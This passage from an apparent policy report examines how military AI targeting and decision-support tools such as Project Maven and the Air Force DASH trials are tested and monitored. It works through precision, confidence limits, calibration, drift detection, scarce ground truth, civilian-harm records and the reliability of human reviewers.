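| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The tool finds 90 of the 100 targets, but it also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 other objects, which is 495 false alerts. Only 90 of its 585 alerts are right, or about 15 per cent. In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *b* the share of objects that are real targets, then

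precision = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)).

A vendor could test the same tool on 5,000 targets and 5,000 other objects. It would raise 4,500 true alerts and 250 false ones, so 95 per cent of its alerts would be right. Either result could be reported honestly, but a commander who relies on the 95 per cent figure in a province where one object in a hundred is a target will be wrong about most alerts.

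Overall accuracy can mislead even more. The tool in the table is about 95 per cent accurate, classifying 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly. A tool that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate but would find no targets.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If another sensor with the same error rates examined the 585 flagged objects, it would confirm 81 of the real targets and about 25 of the false alerts, raising precision to about 77 per cent. Testers have to measure the two sensors together to find out whether their errors are independent.

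### How much a clean test proves

A system that makes no serious error in 300 trials could still have a true error rate close to 1 per cent. If the rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of 300 trials without a serious error would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. A tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 per cent, which would allow roughly 10 serious errors in 1,000 targets.

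If a system makes no errors in *n* trials, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*, so 300 clean trials give a limit of about 1 per cent. A single error in those 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 clean trials, and for one in 10,000 they need about 30,000. The real rate may be far lower than any of these limits.

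The limit matters because a war can involve thousands of targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that the US military struck 13,000 targets in 38 days of its campaign against Iran. If 1 per cent of 13,000 recommendations were seriously wrong, there would be 130 serious errors. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, because nobody has published the real rate.

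The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent and conditions in use match those in the test. But 300 frames from one drone flight over one valley may amount to only a handful of separate tests. A system that made no errors in desert tests could still make many over wheat fields, and conditions can also change after testing ends.

### Published figures for Maven

The best-known accuracy figure for Maven is about 60 per cent, which Military Times attributes to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. The report gave human analysts' accuracy as 84 per cent. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

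These figures are at least two years old, and the models may have changed since. It is also unclear what "60 per cent" measures. It could be sensitivity, meaning the software missed 40 of every 100 objects it should have found, or precision, meaning 40 of every 100 labels were wrong. Neither measure alone shows both how many objects the software missed and how many false alarms it raised. The comparison with analysts suggests that people were better at recognising an object in front of them, although software can search far more images.

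Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports a higher figure from an earlier test, in which an algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into combat trials. The drop to 60 per cent does not show that Maven got worse, because the earlier test used video from one type of drone and a different set of objects.

CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven partly through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises with the soldiers who would use the system. In a demonstration in North Carolina in 2020, software searched satellite images, identified a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it before a message went to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The demonstration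 showed that the whole sequence could work, but one correct identification is almost no evidence of how often the software would mistake other objects, such as tractors, for tanks.

In 2024, the corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C" and said officials would welcome any system that performed better, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals.

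No newer accuracy figure has appeared publicly. In September 2026 Stanley and another senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, praised Maven's speed and growing popularity, but Harper reports no error rate from either. The number of targets struck with Maven's help measures output rather than accuracy, since it would include the Minab school.

Testers also need to check whether a tool's confidence levels can be trusted, because an officer who sees "90 per cent" on the screen has little reason to ask for a second look. If a tool is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 labels it marks "90 per cent" are correct. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting tool was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, whose remarks Military Times repeats. Simpson attributed the failure to training on the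 wrong data. His account covers one experimental tool, but it shows why testers should compare stated confidence with results.

### The Air Force's trials of machine-made plans

The US Air Force has published more recent figures for software that proposes plans, from three two-week experiments it ran in Las Vegas in 2025 under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams built tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, and the Air Force compared results with and without the tools.

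In the first experiment, in April, crews worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to ExecutiveGov. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the Air Force claimed that the software made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the crews had already done a similar scenario.

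The second experiment, in July, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the AI tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as human teams, and were "on par" with people in accuracy. In one case, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

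Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme, was more cautious. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, but not all of the software's plans were workable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he described a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He added that two weeks was too short to build in the necessary checks. Claude's account and the official one can both be true, since software "on par" with people could still produce many bad plans if people do too.

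The number of plans also makes them hard to check. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 per cent of 6,000 plans were valid, 1,800 would be invalid. A reviewer who spent one minute on each plan would need 100 hours to check them all. It also takes an expert to notice errors like the infrared weapon.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force release by Henley, reports that in the third experiment, in September, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

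This result counts against assuming that human planning is the safe alternative. But 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, and Henley gives neither the other tools' scores nor the number of plans. If the figure came from 32 good plans out of 33, the tool's true rate could be as low as about 84 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The human score also came from a scenario that Air Force training does not usually cover, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026).

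Weather was again a weak point because the simulation could not fully include it. Organisers added events such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that the tools had overcome the kind of problem Claude described after the previous experiment.

The Air Force has continued the trials in 2026 but has so far published less about their accuracy. In May it linked tools for three tasks: recommending what to do about a target, matching a weapon to it and building the full plan. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one officer said his team could now finish five or six assignments in the time one used to take. Analysis of the data was still under way when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Another DASH followed in July, and the official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI,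 Space Force integration*, again gives no accuracy rate.

An error rate for the linked system would be especially useful because errors add up along a chain, which testing each tool separately would not show. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time.

### Why language models are harder to test

Maven includes Claude, a language model that writes text in response to a question or instruction. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that commercial language models may not have had enough testing for security and reliability before the military used them.

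An image detector normally gives the same picture the same score every time. A language model builds its answer in small pieces and usually picks each piece at random from several likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. Engineers can set the model to always pick the most likely piece, but the answers may still vary. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab tried this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) and still got dozens of different replies to the same prompt. They traced the variation to the way servers group requests from many users, which slightly changes the rounding in the calculations.

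One correct answer is weak evidence that a model is reliable. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts on average, a tester who asks 20 times has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing it. The tester would need to ask about 300 times for a 95 per cent chance.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Asking "What military activity is there at this site?" instead of "What is this site used for?" suggests part of the answer. A test with 50 questions, five wordings of each and 300 attempts per wording would produce 75,000 answers. Somebody would then have to mark them, often with no single right answer to check against. For example, a summary of the file on the Minab site could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the analyst's remark from 2019.

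Vendors also replace their models often, sometimes under the same product name. If they do so without telling users, the old test results describe software no longer in use. The White House rule against material changes without government approval should help, but only if officials can recognise which changes are material.

Test conditions can also affect the result. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which advanced language models showed a strong bias towards escalation when time was short. A test without a deadline might not reveal this bias. They propose testing the models in realistic simulated "military ranges" that include time pressure and a risk of escalation.

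Organisers of the third DASH experiment watched for hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant outputs from an AI model, and said they saw none. Henley quotes the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, who called this a positive outcome but warned about models that have not learned military jargon and acronyms. Readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the hallucination rate from this result without knowing how many outputs the organisers examined.

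### Who requires testing now

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after a series of weapons failures, including deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The office must oversee operational testing of programmes above certain cost thresholds and of others that officials designate. A tool that ranks targets but falls below those thresholds can therefore go without this oversight unless officials designate it.

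In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Sources give different figures for its previous size. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, while CBS News counted 118 civilians. Senator Warren's office (2026), citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Authorised posts can include vacancies, which may explain part of the difference.

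A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. POGO reports that the office also removed 99 programmes from its oversight list, although GAO says several factors contributed to the reductions. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes. It also noted a possible need for more secure workspace, without which testers may struggle to examine classified systems.

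Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Pentagon to set up a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures (summarised in Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The framework is due by June 2027, and the Pentagon must finish assessing its major AI systems by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Maven's assessment could come almost two years after the Minab strike.

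The act does not specify how accurate a system must be. It defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and it excludes systems that are only in research or testing. Maven easily meets this definition. But some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, and a faulty targeting tool used by ten people can do more harm than a faulty email-drafting tool used by 10,000.

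The assessment may also lack independence. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, currently Stanley, leads the assessment team and has publicly celebrated Maven's part in the Iran campaign. He may still run a rigorous assessment, but his office has more at stake in the result than an outside tester would.

Britain's main policy is the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, whose first part appeared in November 2024. It applies to defence AI generally, including decision-support tools that are not weapons, so its scope is broader than that of the US autonomy directive. It treats testing as part of managing risk from design through to use, and makes named senior officers responsible for that process. The policy cannot show how thoroughly British forces test a particular tool.

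### Whether weapons reviews cover decision support

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

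A decision-support system is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the debate is about whether it counts as a "means or method" of warfare. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the Pentagon should treat these systems as such and make legal review mandatory. The argument is that a tool that ranks targets, chooses munitions and estimates civilian harm changes how forces fight, even though a person approves each strike.

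The main objection is that such a definition has no obvious limit. Maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets also influence attacks, and lawyers cannot review them all as weapons. A system like Maven also has many uses, some lawful and some not, so a general verdict on it might mean little.

Choosing which tools to review by their function would answer most of this objection. States could review tools that identify or rank targets, recommend weapons or estimate civilian harm, and exempt tools that forecast the weather. Lawyers could then approve a tool for particular uses, such as finding vehicles in open desert, and require a new review before anyone used it to classify buildings in a city. They would still need good test data to set those limits.

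### The case for faster fielding

Hegseth defended the staff cuts by arguing that much of the test office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports. He went further in his AI strategy memo of January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, writing that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend.

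There are good reasons to field tools quickly. Troops keep using a worse tool while a better one waits for approval, and human planning also has a high error rate if the DASH figures are roughly right. A language model may be obsolete before a long test ends. Users also find problems that testers miss, and the services can still run tests without a large central office. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), some former officials said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

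Critics reply that a second opinion matters most when the people running a programme want it to succeed. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Pentagon's fast-track route for new weapons makes this more likely. In 2024 the test office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of that route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The next year it lost most of its civilian staff.

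Learning from users works much better for some errors than for others. A supply officer whose software sends fuel to the wrong base will hear about it within days. A targeting officer whose software mislabels a building may never find out, because the damage assessment can still record a hit. Releasing a tool early and fixing it later is therefore reasonable for supply software, but the case for it is weak for target identification, where a mistake can kill people before anyone can learn from it.

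Testing can be made faster without making it less independent. GAO has recommended involving testers while officials are still planning how to buy a system, testing in repeated rounds, and collecting users' views throughout. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. Early involvement would let testers find a detector's trouble with harvesters while engineers could still retrain it cheaply, but it requires people with time and expertise, and DOT&E now has far fewer of them.

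## Monitoring a system in operation

A test measures a system's error rate in the conditions the testers chose. Once troops are using the system, the seasons change, the enemy tries new camouflage and records go out of date. Such a change is called drift if it alters the error rate. To detect drift, someone has to keep measuring the error rate while the system is in use.

Methods for monitoring AI systems in operation are immature even outside the military. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), a report by the US standards institute based on three workshops and a literature review, found repeated calls for more guidance. It divides monitoring into six categories, which the news brief *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026) lists as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. In its summary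 of the report, the consultancy iason includes drift, obtaining reliable ground truth and logs scattered across many systems among the difficulties, and all three are worse in war.

### The monitoring loop

Monitoring repeats five steps:

1. Log what happened. The system stores each output with the inputs behind it, the software version and what the user did next.
2. Obtain ground truth for as many outputs as possible.
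3. Compare. Staff match outputs with outcomes and calculate the rates of false alarms and misses separately.
4. Raise an alarm. If a rate passes a limit that the command set in advance, the monitor alerts a named person.
5. Decide whether to restrict use. That person can leave the tool alone, limit it to conditions where it works, require a second source for every output, or suspend it.

Suppose a detector labels a combine harvester a howitzer, with a stated confidence of 88 per cent. A useful log entry should contain the drone image and the time it was taken, the label and confidence, the model version, and the date of the no-strike list on the map. It should also record that an analyst opened the image for six seconds and accepted the label.

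If engineers replace the model midweek and the system's log omits the version, that week's error rate mixes two models, and nobody can tell whether the new one is worse. If the log omits how long an analyst spent on an image, nobody can tell whether the analyst examined it or just clicked through. The log also has to keep the outputs that users rejected or never opened, or it will cover only the cases in which people trusted the tool.

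The US military may not even have a record of whether software was used in a given strike. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Centcom's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that computer vision had helped identify targets. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student who was standing near a parked car, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally.

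Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports Centcom's response when Airwars and The Independent asked about the software's part in the civilian's death. A spokesperson first replied that there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. If the second answer is right, the basis for the first is unclear. Nobody could calculate an error rate for strikes that used Maven either, because nobody could identify those strikes.

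Airwars has read hundreds of the military's reviews of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose the target. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, has created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. The label would help a monitor only if it were copied from the marked image into every later document, including the target file and the record of the strike.

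### The Army's memo on a system without user logs

In 2025 a US Army official found that a prototype command system did not record much of what its users did. The system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, had a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that "we cannot see what users are doing" and that the Army should treat the system as very high risk.

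*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025, for Reuters) reported that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and that no log tracked what they did. The platform also hosted outside applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities, and three others each had over 200 still to be assessed. Pomerleau, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, reported that Chiulli also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

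Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters the developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Army officials said the fixes had allowed an exercise to go ahead on time on 15 September, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*.

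These replies do not contradict the memo, which described the prototype on one date and covered software that Palantir had not written. But they come from the system's buyer and sellers, and fixing vulnerabilities in code is different from recording what users do.

In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, working with Palantir, to provide the system's shared data layer, the first major contract beyond the prototype (Breaking Defense, 2026). According to Army officials cited in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews, and security teams keep scanning the software during use. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour from one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it.

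That is a complete monitoring loop, from log to restriction, but it covers only NIST's security category. A security scan would not flag an application that mistakes harvesters for howitzers if its code has no flaws and its behavior hasn't changed.

The NGC2 exercise also showed that a commander needs another way to work before suspending a tool. Some soldiers temporarily lost parts of the platform through connection problems, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. A unit that no longer keeps such a backup will find it much harder to switch off software it has begun to doubt.

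### Checks on the inputs

Some checks examine the data going into the system and need no ground truth, so they can give a warning before anyone acts on an output.

An age check compares the date of a record with a limit that depends on what the record describes. A sighting of a mobile launcher may be useless after an hour, while the position of a bridge stays accurate for years. For a site, the date should be when someone last confirmed what it was used for. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019 without correcting its entry, so a check based on the latest review could have treated the record as current. Someone also has to act on the alerts, and senior commanders reportedly bypassed those about old intelligence in Iran.

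A conflict check flags sources that disagree. If the military database lists a barracks where a public map shows a clinic, the software can hold the proposal until an analyst resolves the disagreement. Agreement between sources is much less informative, because they may be wrong for the same reason.

Engineers detect unfamiliar conditions by comparing new images with the training images on features such as brightness, camera angle, resolution and terrain, and flagging those far outside the usual range. Maven's history shows why this is needed. In new terrain with uncertain conditions, its first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent, and at times below 10 per cent. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites these figures from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, through The Intercept, an American news site. According to Airwars, snow,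 dense foliage and decoys also hinder the software.

A warning about unfamiliar conditions means that the old test results may no longer apply. The error rate may not have risen, since a detector may work well on unfamiliar images and fail on ordinary ones. The image comparisons would also miss a fuel store that has become a bakery, because the building looks the same from above.

### Checking stated confidence

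Staff can check a tool's confidence levels against outcomes. For example, a unit could check whether each of 200 labels from a detector was correct, then group the labels by the confidence shown on the screen.

| Stated confidence | Labels checked | Correct labels expected | Correct labels found | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 | 70% |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 39 | 65% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

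Chance could easily explain the shortfall of three correct labels in the 70 per cent group, but not the shortfall of 20 in the 90 per cent group. If the detector were right 90 per cent of the time, the great majority of 100-label samples would contain between 84 and 96 correct labels.

The gap between stated and actual rates averages 11.5 percentage points over all 200 labels. Statisticians call this average the expected calibration error. Reporting it alone would hide the most important finding, that most of the excess confidence is in the 90 per cent group.

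Engineers can correct the display so that it shows 70 per cent where it used to show 90. This gives users a more accurate figure but does not make the detector any better at distinguishing howitzers from harvesters. The correction lasts only until conditions change again, so the unit has to keep verifying labels.

### How long it takes to detect drift

Suppose tests put a tool's error rate at 5 per cent, and the unit wants to know if the rate has doubled to 10 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, which is a one-sided significance level of 5 per cent. It also wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing if the rate really has doubled, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. The number of verified outcomes it needs is

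*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 150.

The figures 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance at each error rate, and the denominator is the size of the rise. In 150 outcomes the unit would expect seven or eight errors at the old rate and 15 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 12 or 13.

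If staff verify only one output in ten, they need about 1,500 outputs to collect those 150 verified outcomes. At the new rate, about 150 of the 1,500 outputs would be wrong, 75 more than at the old rate. Even after 1,500 outputs, the monitor would miss the change one time in five.

Smaller increases take far longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 5 to 6 per cent with the same confidence takes about 3,100 verified outcomes, or 31,000 outputs if a tenth are verified. If each target struck in the Iran campaign had started as one output from the tool, the tool would have produced 1,500 outputs in four or five days, and verifying a tenth of them would probably have taken much longer.

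The calculation assumes that the unit checks the results once, after 150 outcomes. If staff recalculate after every new outcome, they will get too many false alarms, because each check is another chance to mistake bad luck for drift. A cumulative sum chart is better suited to continuous monitoring. In this example, each error adds 13 points to a running score and each correct output subtracts one, but the score cannot fall below zero. At a 5 per cent error rate, 20 outcomes contain one error on average, so the score tends to drop by six. At 10 per cent, they contain two errors on average, so it tends to rise by eight. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a limit, which the designers base on how many false alarms the unit can tolerate.

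An overall error rate can also hide a serious local fault. A detector that works in the desert but fails in wheat fields may still have an average error rate of 5 per cent if most of its images show desert. Splitting the results by terrain would expose the fault, but it would require about 150 verified outcomes for each terrain.

### Why ground truth is scarce in war

These calculations depend on staff being able to find out what was true. After a strike, staff usually rely on damage assessment, which may confirm that the missile hit the vehicle but not who was in it. On 1 April 2018 a US strike near El Buur, in central Somalia, killed five people. US Africa Command announced the next day that all five were "terrorists" and that no civilians had died. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead (The Intercept, 2019). Until then, a monitor that relied on official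 results would have counted the strike as correct.

Units may also presume that the people they kill were enemy combatants. *When official narratives on drone strikes become the sole reported truth*, an opinion article from TRT World, cites a 2012 New York Times report that Washington counted every man of military age in a strike zone as an enemy combatant until someone proved otherwise. Practice may have changed since then. Under such a rule, a tool that picked out the wrong man would still be credited with a success unless someone cleared his name.

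Finding out more about a strike usually means talking to people in the area. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told The Intercept (2019) that, as far as Amnesty could tell, Africom did no investigations on the ground in Somalia. None of the 150 people Amnesty interviewed had ever spoken to an American or Somali official about the strikes.

Africom confirmed that it had carried out strikes near Jamaame, in southern Somalia, on 14 and 15 November 2025, but said in 2026 that the evidence did not show that they had probably caused the 10 to 12 reported civilian deaths. It did not say whether its staff had interviewed witnesses, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths in the area, but its data also cover ground fighting and do not show who caused each death.

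"More likely than not" is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to accept responsibility, but in monitoring, a case that falls short of it remains unresolved and should not be counted as correct. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, staff verify 100 of them and ten prove wrong. The error rate among the verified outputs is 10 per cent. Counting the other 900 as correct would lower it to 1 per cent.

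The choice of source can affect a civilian casualty estimate as much as the arithmetic does. Africom has confirmed six civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars has recorded 103 suspected incidents with up to 170 deaths, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian. Airwars includes uncertain allegations and Africom leaves out deaths it could not confirm, so the true number may lie between the two figures.

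Ground truth can also come too late to use. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (August 2026) reported that the Pentagon had acknowledged the civilian deaths from two strikes in Yemen in 2025. If a decision-support system had contributed to such a strike, its vendor might have replaced the model several times by then.

The least is known about the targets that people reject. Suppose a tool proposes 100 targets, 20 of them wrongly, and reviewers catch 15 of the wrong ones. The force strikes the remaining 85, including five mistakes. Anyone who follows up only the strikes will find an error rate of about 6 per cent, although the tool's rate is 20 per cent. When reviewers are too busy to check the proposals, the error rate among strikes will rise towards 20 per cent.

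A unit can get a less biased estimate of the tool's errors by randomly selecting a few cases each week, including rejected proposals and, to estimate misses, areas the tool marked as empty. A separate team would then examine them with different sensors or sources. This takes analysts and aircraft away from other work, but cases discovered without sampling are a poor substitute because they tend to be the ones that journalists could reach or that happened near friendly troops.

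### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars published an attempt to assess Maven from outside. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017. Maven arrived at Baledogle air base in Somalia that month, according to Manson's reporting, which Shabibi also cites in the Airwars version, *Maven's dawn*. The table gives the published counts, as Bot Mutiny reports them, and the deaths per strike calculated from them.

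| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The civilian death toll more than tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also appears to have risen, but if the proportions were 9 of 64 and 31 of 153, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide roughly one time in four.

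The rules for strikes in Somalia also changed at about the same time. They had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. In 2017 the Trump administration declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities", loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more widely. Informed Comment (2018) describes how the declaration bypassed an elaborate White House approval process from 2013 and allowed a sharp increase in strikes in Somalia and Yemen. The new rules were in force for months before Maven arrived, so they already applied during part of the "before" period.

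A change in who collected the records also complicates the comparison. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information about strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. A different collector can find more or fewer deaths, and the change came in the middle of the "after" period.

Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed to the deaths, and that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes AI's role almost impossible to establish. Palantir told the two organisations that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The study found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, though it does not disprove Palantir's claim. Maven may have added to the deaths without making any errors, because one of its purposes is to find more targets, and more strikes on correctly identified fighters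 can still kill more bystanders.

Manson's low accuracy figures are also inconclusive. The Intercept does not apply them to Somalia, and Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone video from that country, so its terrain should have been better represented in the training data than most. A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, which would require a log of which strikes used it.

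### Who should watch the monitor

At least four groups could watch a monitoring system, and each would miss something.

| Who watches | What they are well placed to see | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The unit using the tool | Odd outputs, local conditions and user habits, often within hours | Errors too rare to show in one unit's results; harm discovered after the unit has gone home |
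| The programme office that buys the tool | Patterns across many units; the effect of a new version | Local faults that an average hides; weaknesses in a programme it wants to succeed |
| An independent tester | Weak methods, biased samples and limits set too generously | Changes between visits; classified systems it cannot enter |
| The vendor | Software faults and changes in the model's behaviour | The outcome of secret strikes; how troops used the outputs; faults it has a commercial reason to blame on the data |

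The unit should receive the alarm first, because its commander can stop using the tool immediately. However, a single unit will rarely have enough evidence to detect drift. If ten similar units each verify 15 outcomes, none of them can tell a 5 per cent error rate from a 10 per cent one, but the programme office can pool their results into a sample of 150 outcomes.

An independent tester is the best choice to set the alarm limits and recheck a random sample of cases, because the programme office benefits when the monitor raises few alarms. In the United States, the natural choice would be the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), if it has enough staff left. The vendor needs enough of the technical log to diagnose a fault, and the military could remove the locations and outcomes of strikes before sharing it.

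All four would have marked Maven's output on the Minab site as correct if they had checked it against MIDB, so at least one of them has to use a source outside the targeting databases, such as recent images, public websites or people who live nearby.

They also have to agree on who performs each check. If a monitoring plan for Maven had required naming the person responsible for the age check, someone might have noticed before the war that some Centcom staff were relying on the software to do it.

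## How often human reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

The last protection against a wrong recommendation from a decision-support system is often a reviewer who can reject it. In experiments, people's willingness to follow bad advice varies widely and tends to be greater when they are less sure of their own judgement. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), West Point cadets who could compare an aircraft with a guide followed wrong advice from an AI about 8 per cent of the time. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), civilians did a much harder task in which a robot disagreed with them at random, and they changed their answers most of the times it disagreed.

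Neither figure is the error rate of a real headquarters, but together they show which conditions make review weak.

### Review as a detection task

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong recommendation or by rejecting a right one. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones but also rejects 10 per cent of the right ones.

| | Wrong recommendations | Right recommendations | Total |
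|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Accepted | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The review cuts the error rate from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. But correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by so much that 70 per cent of the recommendations the reviewer rejects are correct. A commander who notices this may tell the reviewer to trust the tool more.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, helps to predict what would happen next. It separates a reviewer's discrimination, meaning how well they can tell right from wrong recommendations, from their threshold, meaning how much doubt they need before they reject one. The usual measure of discrimination is

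*d′* = *z*(share of wrong recommendations caught) − *z*(share of right recommendations rejected),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For this reviewer, *d′* is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.12. If discrimination stays the same and only the threshold moves, the results change as follows.

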